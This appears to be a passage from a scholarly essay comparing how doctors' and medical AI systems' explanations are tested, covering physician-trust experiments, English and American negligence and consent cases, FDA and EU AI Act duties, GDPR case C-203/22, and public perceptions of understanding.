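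Doctors also need time to read the reasons. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) withheld the model's reasoning from doctors at a primary care clinic, largely because it was too long to read before they saw each patient. The researchers doubted that reading it would have improved the doctors' diagnoses but didn't test this.

### Explanations that agree with the doctor

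Doctors may trust an explanation because it agrees with what they already know. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. It used imaginary image classifiers, an older kind of AI than today's language models. Participants saw chest X-rays with highlighted areas that supposedly showed what each classifier had relied on, along with a score for how faithful the highlighting was. They also learned that all the classifiers were 97% accurate. They then said whether they would recommend each one.

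The doctors' trust depended on whether the highlighted area was where they would have looked for the disease. The students' trust tended to follow the faithfulness score, though not all of their results were significant. The researchers had taught the students, but not the doctors, to tell male monarch butterflies from females. When the pictures showed butterflies, the students relied on that knowledge and the doctors followed the score. So the difference came from knowledge of the subject rather than medical training itself.

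The doctors were partly right, because a doctor should be wary of a classifier if a faithful explanation shows that it relies on the wrong part of the lung. But it is a mistake to trust a classifier because the highlighting is in the right place when the score shows that the highlighting has little to do with how the classifier works. The students' use of the score doesn't show that laypeople are good judges of faithfulness, since they could go by it only because the researchers provided it. A patient reading a chatbot's answer has no such score.

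### A colleague's reasons

It would be unfair to hold these results against AI if doctors misled each other just as easily. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a list of findings and a diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong, and the researchers had written plausible findings to support them.

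Radiologists were about 40% more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine were about 38% more accurate. Whether they thought the advice came from Dr. Johnson or an AI made no significant difference, even though radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as worse. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians accepted both wrong diagnoses. They may have done even worse than these figures, because Gaube and colleagues counted anyone who rejected a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever they proposed instead.

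On this evidence, doctors are no better at spotting a colleague's bad advice than an AI's, which supports the parity argument. But the experiment can't show how much the findings added to the diagnosis, because every diagnosis came with findings. The physicians also couldn't ask Dr. Johnson why he was so sure. And as Gaube and colleagues point out, doctors usually look at a case before asking a colleague for advice, whereas an AI system may give its opinion first.

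A later experiment by the same group, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), did vary the explanation. Some physicians saw marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was, and others saw the same advice without marks. The marks made physicians who weren't radiologists 5.7% more accurate, while the improvement among radiologists was smaller and not significant. The benefit didn't depend significantly on whether physicians were told the advice came from a person or an AI. All the advice was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether marks help physicians reject wrong advice or make them more likely to accept it.

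### When the reader can check

None of these experiments measured whether doctors make better decisions with a faithful explanation than with an unfaithful one for the same answer. Han and colleagues came closest, but measured trust in imaginary systems. We can still infer when faithfulness should matter from what the reader can check.

Suppose an AI system suggests that a breathless man has an embolism, citing a pulse of 112 and a swollen calf. His doctor can take his pulse and measure both calves. If she confirms the findings, she has her own grounds for ordering a scan, whether or not those findings produced the AI's answer. A plausible explanation is enough here because she uses it as a list of things to check, much as the factory workers used their heat maps.

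Checking whether a cited source supports an answer is less reliable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether the passages supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't. But when they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer only 35% of the time if a citation seemed to support the AI's, compared with 92% if none did.

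The last two figures come from only 48 decisions, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously. Apparent support was a useful sign on average. The AI was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians judging a question saw support, and 66% of the time otherwise. But a passage can correctly state that a swollen calf suggests a clot without showing that this man has one. The doctor also has to look for what the explanation leaves out. If the man has a fever and is coughing up green phlegm, checking that the explanation is right about his pulse and calf won't remind her to consider pneumonia.

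A plausible explanation is not enough when the reader can't check the findings it cites or doesn't know what they imply. Someone worried about a mole can see that it is asymmetrical but can't tell whether that makes it a melanoma. A radiologist may be equally unable to judge an AI's explanation if it cites a pattern too subtle for her to see. An unfaithful explanation then makes the answer more persuasive without giving her any more reason to believe it. She would be better off with just the answer and a record of how often the system is right about similar patients.

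Faithfulness also matters when the doctor checks a finding the AI cited and it turns out to be wrong. As with the calf that had been swollen for ten years, this is a reason to doubt the AI's answer only if the answer depended on that finding. If she doesn't know whether it did, she has to judge the remaining evidence herself, as she would if the AI had given no reasons.

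## What law, medical practice and the public require of each

Doctors who explain a diagnosis almost never have to show that the reasons they give are the ones that led them to it. Judges ask whether a competent doctor could have acted the same way, and teachers ask whether the doctor's written reasoning is sound. AI rules require developers to disclose far more than any doctor has to, but they seldom require anyone to check whether a system's stated reasons produced its answer.

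### What a negligence court asks

Suppose the doctor in the embolism case is wrong. The man has pneumonia, gets worse while he waits for a scan, and sues. An English judge would start from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), in which a man suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy. Nobody had given him a muscle relaxant or held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to do either, and he lost the case. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that a doctor isn't negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The judge compares her with an ordinary skilled doctor and doesn't investigate her psychology.

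Expert witnesses could defend the scan by pointing to the pulse, the calf and the Wells score. It wouldn't matter that last week's patient had made her think of embolism, since the experts would be defending her decision and not how she reached it. If no responsible doctor would defend a decision, the doctor who made it would lose the case even if she described exactly how she had reached it.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that the experts' opinion must have a logical basis. That case did depend on a doctor's account of her own mind, though not on her reasons for a diagnosis. A two-year-old boy had trouble breathing, and the doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. The hospital admitted that she should have come, but she testified that she would not have put a tube in his airway even if she had. The trial judge believed her. The remaining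 question was whether leaving the boy without a tube would have been defensible, and the Lords accepted that it would. The judge could assess whether the doctor seemed honest but could not test whether she was right about what she would have done.

Courts expect an explanation from a doctor who departs from an established guideline, such as one from NICE. If she gives none, Berz writes, they may infer that she was negligent. They want to know whether the departure was justified, so a good reason that occurred to her only afterwards could help her as much as the one she had at the time, provided she didn't pretend to have thought of it then.

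American courts also judge the decision rather than how the doctor reached it. Most states compare a doctor with competent doctors in the same field. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's highest court went further and found two ophthalmologists negligent even though they had followed their profession's custom. They had not tested a young woman for glaucoma because the disease is rare before 40, and she lost much of her sight. The judges thought the test so cheap and harmless that the doctors should have offered it anyway. The result would have been the same even if the doctors' reasons for not testing her were sincere.

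### What the patient has to hear

Consent cases are about what the doctor told the patient. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention it because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was left severely disabled. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would.

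The leading American case, *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), concerned a surgeon who hadn't mentioned a roughly 1% risk of paralysis. A federal appeals court ruled that he should have disclosed what a reasonable patient would want to know. About half the states now use a similar test, while the others go by what doctors customarily disclose.

Under either test, the breathless man is entitled to hear about the risks of the scan and the chance that he has pneumonia instead, which help him judge whether the scan is justified. His doctor does not have to tell him that he looks like last week's patient. She can give him all the information he is entitled to without knowing what made her think of embolism.

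Berz applies the same principles to AI. Like Da Silva, she thinks patients don't need to understand how a system works but should know when AI plays a meaningful part in their care. If doctors know that a system is less accurate for a group that includes the patient, they may have to tell the patient, because that could be a material risk. Most doctors would have nothing comparable to disclose about themselves, because they don't know how often they are wrong about different groups of patients. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reports that some ethicists go further and argue that valid consent requires the patient to know the steps by which the system reached its output. Doctors could not meet that requirement for their own diagnoses.

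### When judges look for the real reason

When the claim is discrimination, judges ask what caused the decision. Suppose a hospital refuses a scan to a woman with the same symptoms as the breathless man. Britain's Equality Act forbids treating someone worse because of their sex, so a plausible medical reason is no defence if her sex caused the refusal. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), a case about a job application, the House of Lords held that an influence counts even if the decision-maker was not conscious of it. Judges often have to infer the real reason by comparing how the decision-maker treated other people in similar circumstances. This resembles judgment analysis, but judges have far fewer cases and no control over how they differ.

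The tribunals that discipline British doctors also consider a doctor's state of mind when the charge is dishonesty. They first establish what she knew or believed, then decide whether ordinary decent people would call her conduct dishonest. A doctor who knowingly writes a false reason in her notes can lose her licence. If she sincerely believes the reason, she has confabulated rather than lied, and the charge should fail.

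Doctors' explanations are sometimes tested for faithfulness, but only after someone alleges bias or deceit, not after an ordinary misdiagnosis.

### Marks for written reasoning

Medical schools and hospitals assess doctors' explanations much more often than courts do. The Revised-IDEA scale, or R-IDEA, which they use for the notes that trainees write when they admit a patient, has a maximum of ten points:

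- up to four for a summary that interprets the patient's main features
- up to two for a list of possible diagnoses in order of likelihood
- up to two for explaining the leading diagnosis
- up to two for explaining the alternatives

The embolism note could earn both points for the leading diagnosis, because it links the pulse and the calf to a clot. If the doctor had written only "he looks just like a man I saw last week", she would probably have earned neither, although that explanation would have been faithful. Scoring this way is reasonable if the aim is to teach trainees to justify a diagnosis, but supervisors who want to know how a trainee thinks will learn less from a high score than they might expect.

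In a 2024 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Cabral and co-authors gave GPT-4 and 39 physicians cases that unfolded in stages, and scored their written reasoning with R-IDEA. GPT-4 had a median score of 10, compared with 9 for the 21 attending physicians and 8 for the 18 residents. It also made clearly incorrect statements in its reasoning more often than the residents did. GPT-4 is now an old model, and later ones write better notes, but the result shows that even it could produce what examiners look for in a note, however it reached its diagnoses.

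### Reviewing the basis of software's advice in the United States

In the United States, doctors can use some diagnostic software that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has never reviewed. A 2016 law exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECG traces. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision rather than direct it. And it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

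The last condition is the nearest thing in American law to a demand that medical AI explain itself, but it isn't a general duty. Software that fails it can still reach the market as a device, and the FDA's review of devices is mainly about whether they are safe and effective. The agency's current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and is not binding. It recommends that developers provide the following:

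- the purpose of the software, and the professionals and patients it is for
- the information it needs, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results
- relevant facts about the individual patient, along with anything missing or unexpected in the input

The FDA wants this background even when the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which it says gets worse when they have to act quickly. It therefore doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition. According to an article in the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance dropped most of the earlier language under which such software automatically failed the third condition, and now addresses the issue under the fourth.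 A program that suggests an embolism in an emergency department would probably need regulation either way. One that suggests diagnoses at a routine appointment, from symptoms and laboratory results, might not.

Whether this requires a faithful explanation depends on what "basis" means. If a program checks a patient's details against a guideline, the guideline both produces the advice and justifies it. The FDA's example of such a program shows the doctor how the patient matched the criteria. With a language model, the stated justification can differ from what produced the answer. The model might cite the patient's calf and a guideline on embolism when its answer depended on a nurse's remark in the chart. The doctor could review everything it cited, find it correct, and still not know that the remark had affected the answer.

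The FDA asks developers to identify the inputs that a recommendation relies on, which a strict reader could treat as a demand for faithfulness. But it doesn't recommend the tests that researchers use, such as changing a cited finding to see whether the answer changes. For the doctor's review, it mentions only usability testing, which can show whether doctors understand the information but not whether an explanation is faithful. In practice, then, developers have to document their software and help doctors judge whether its advice is justified.

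### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties, but most of those that matter for diagnosis are not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone its main requirements for high-risk AI, partly because the technical standards were late. Most diagnostic AI will count as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the Act still covers medical devices and that they have until 2 August 2028 to comply. Berz's article, published before the amendments, says most of the Act's obligations begin in August 2026.

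Many hospitals may still be using systems in 2028 that the new duties don't cover. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

When the duties apply, Article 13 will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the people who use them to interpret their output. The instructions must state how accurate a system is and how its developers tested this, and must include, where applicable, information relevant to explaining its output. Hospitals will have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but patients often don't discover a mistake for a year or more, so the logs may be gone by the time a patient sues. The duties mostly require documentation, with some help in interpreting results. A developer could comply with a good manual and a heat map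 without showing that the heat map is faithful, unless future standards require it.

These duties could change again before they apply. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes a European Commission proposal to make the rules for medical devices the main framework for medical AI. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, warns that exempting devices from the AI Act and reducing independent testing could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out such tests, so it has a commercial interest in them.

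The transparency duties in Article 50 did take effect on 2 August 2026, as Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, explains. Among other things, people must know when they are dealing with an AI system. A patient who describes his breathlessness to a chatbot should therefore know that it is a chatbot, but Article 50 doesn't entitle him to the reasons for its answers.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives someone whom a decision significantly harms the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in it and of the decision's main elements. Whoever used the system, such as a hospital, must provide the explanation, even if a person made the final decision. If a doctor simply accepted the AI's suggestion, a hospital that said she had decided from the pulse and the calf would be misdescribing the AI's role. Article 86 therefore requires some faithfulness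 about how the hospital reached its decision, though it doesn't clearly require the hospital to find out what drove the AI's output.

However, this right covers only the uses of AI listed in an annex to the Act. The list includes systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first, but not diagnostic devices in general. If AI put the breathless man at the back of the queue, he might be able to demand an explanation, but probably not if it mistook his pneumonia for an embolism. It is also doubtful that anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 itself was not postponed, but the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027.

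### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The European rule that comes closest to requiring faithful explanations is in data-protection law, and the leading case concerns a mobile phone contract. A phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check had found her too great a risk. When she asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had assessed her, it gave her information suggesting that her credit was good, which couldn't explain the refusal.

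The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this includes an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The person must be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that a full answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

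The word "actually" means that a convincing but false account of a company's procedure would not be enough. The judges' suggestion also closely resembles what Zerilli and colleagues wanted from a car insurer, an explanation that others can check. Nobody has such a right against a doctor. The GDPR entitles patients to copies of their records, but not to a tested account of how the doctor's conclusions would have differed if the calf had been normal.

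The ruling has limited reach in medicine because the right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means. If a doctor considers an AI system's suggestion and then makes her own diagnosis, the patient probably can't invoke the right. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue that a doctor who nearly always accepts a system's output is in the lender's position. No ruling has settled whether that argument works for diagnosis, and new EU judgments no longer bind British courts.

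The rule may change. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, reported in July that a separate package of proposed GDPR amendments still had to go through the EU's legislative process, and that disagreement among governments had delayed a vote.

### Missing reasons in court

When a patient sues over a diagnosis that involved AI, Berz doesn't think the doctor is negligent simply for disagreeing with a system that is more accurate than the average doctor. She thinks a doctor could have a duty to follow the system's advice only if using it is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand "in clinically relevant terms" why it made the recommendation.

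The last condition seems to require faithful explanations, since an unfaithful one doesn't tell the doctor why the system made its recommendation. But Berz doesn't say how faithful they must be, and she would accept tools such as LIME and heat maps, which can be wrong about the system's reasons. She also suggests that a doctor might be liable for failing to investigate when a heat map highlights an area that doesn't fit the system's diagnosis. That is fair if the map shows what the system relied on, but otherwise the court would be blaming the doctor for ignoring a meaningless warning. Berz doesn't discuss language models, whose written reasons would make this problem harder because they usually do fit the diagnosis.

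Her argument about missing evidence is more persuasive. English judges sometimes hold a gap in the records against the party who should have filled it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to take noise measurements it was obliged to take, so the court looked more favourably on the suing worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the judge refused to draw an adverse conclusion from a missing log of telephone calls, because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz thinks the same principle should apply to AI. She writes that a hospital that fails to keep a system's outputs, or a record of how the doctor weighed them, "may not be permitted to hide inside" the black box.

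This would leave a hospital with a stronger duty to record what its AI did than what its doctors thought. A doctor must keep notes of her findings, diagnosis and plan, but she has no duty to record that a patient reminded her of another patient, so a court cannot hold the lack of such a record against her. The difference is partly justified, because a computer can log its inputs and outputs automatically, while a doctor may never have noticed the resemblance. But the log would show only that the system received a pulse of 112 and suggested an embolism, not whether the pulse affected the suggestion.

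### What the public thinks it understands

Laws that require more explanation of AI decisions than of doctors' decisions may reflect what the public wants. Zerilli and colleagues suspected that people ask for so much explanation from AI because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner tested this in online experiments, published in 2022 as *The Human Black-Box*. Young (2022) describes the experiments for the British Psychological Society in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*.

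In the first experiment, people read about either an expert or an algorithm that had to judge whether a defendant would reoffend, whether an MRI scan showed disease, or whom to hire after a video interview. They then rated how well they understood how it would decide. In all three situations, people thought they understood the human better. Another group had to explain how the decision would work before rating their understanding. Explaining lowered ratings for both, but more for the human expert, and in some cases the gap disappeared.

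The researchers think people assume an expert makes decisions roughly as they would. In another experiment, the researchers asked some participants to think about how they themselves differed from a radiologist or from an algorithm. This lowered participants' ratings of how well they understood the radiologist, but not the algorithm.

*Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge, 2021), which reports five experiments with 2,699 people in total, found the same illusion. Participants overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions and believed they understood them better than an algorithm's, which made them less willing to use the algorithm. A short explanation of how the algorithm worked made them more willing. The effect also appeared outside the laboratory, in a test of Google advertisements for an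 app that checks for skin cancer, with a sample of 14,013.

These experiments measured how well people thought they understood decisions and whether they would use an algorithm, not how much explanation they would require by law, so the results support Zerilli and colleagues' suspicion without proving it. They also leave open whether people really do understand doctors better than algorithms. Explaining the decision removed the gap only in some cases, and Hill could argue that part of the remaining gap was real, because we have long experience of how people think. Young adds that the public may instead trust experts because they had to train and compete for years. She thinks good evidence of an algorithm's record would persuade sceptics more than pointing out that people are inscrutable too.

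Letting public demand set the standard is risky. The short explanations succeeded by making people feel that they understood the algorithm, and a plausible but unfaithful explanation might do that just as well. The same feeling of understanding may be why so few people have asked doctors for better explanations.

The table compares the main checks on doctors with those on AI, including the European duties that don't yet apply.

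| | Doctor | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Teachers and colleagues; a court or tribunal if someone complains | Developers, regulators and outside assessors; the doctor who uses it; a court if someone sues |
| What do they check? | Whether the decision was defensible, what the patient heard, and the quality of the notes; the real reason only if someone alleges discrimination or dishonesty | Safety, accuracy and documentation; the procedure actually applied only for some automated decisions in the EU |
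| When? | During training, then mostly after something has gone wrong | Mostly before sale, with some monitoring afterwards |
| What follows from failure? | Low marks, damages, or loss of the licence to practise | Regulation as a device, refusal of approval, fines, or damages against the hospital or doctor |
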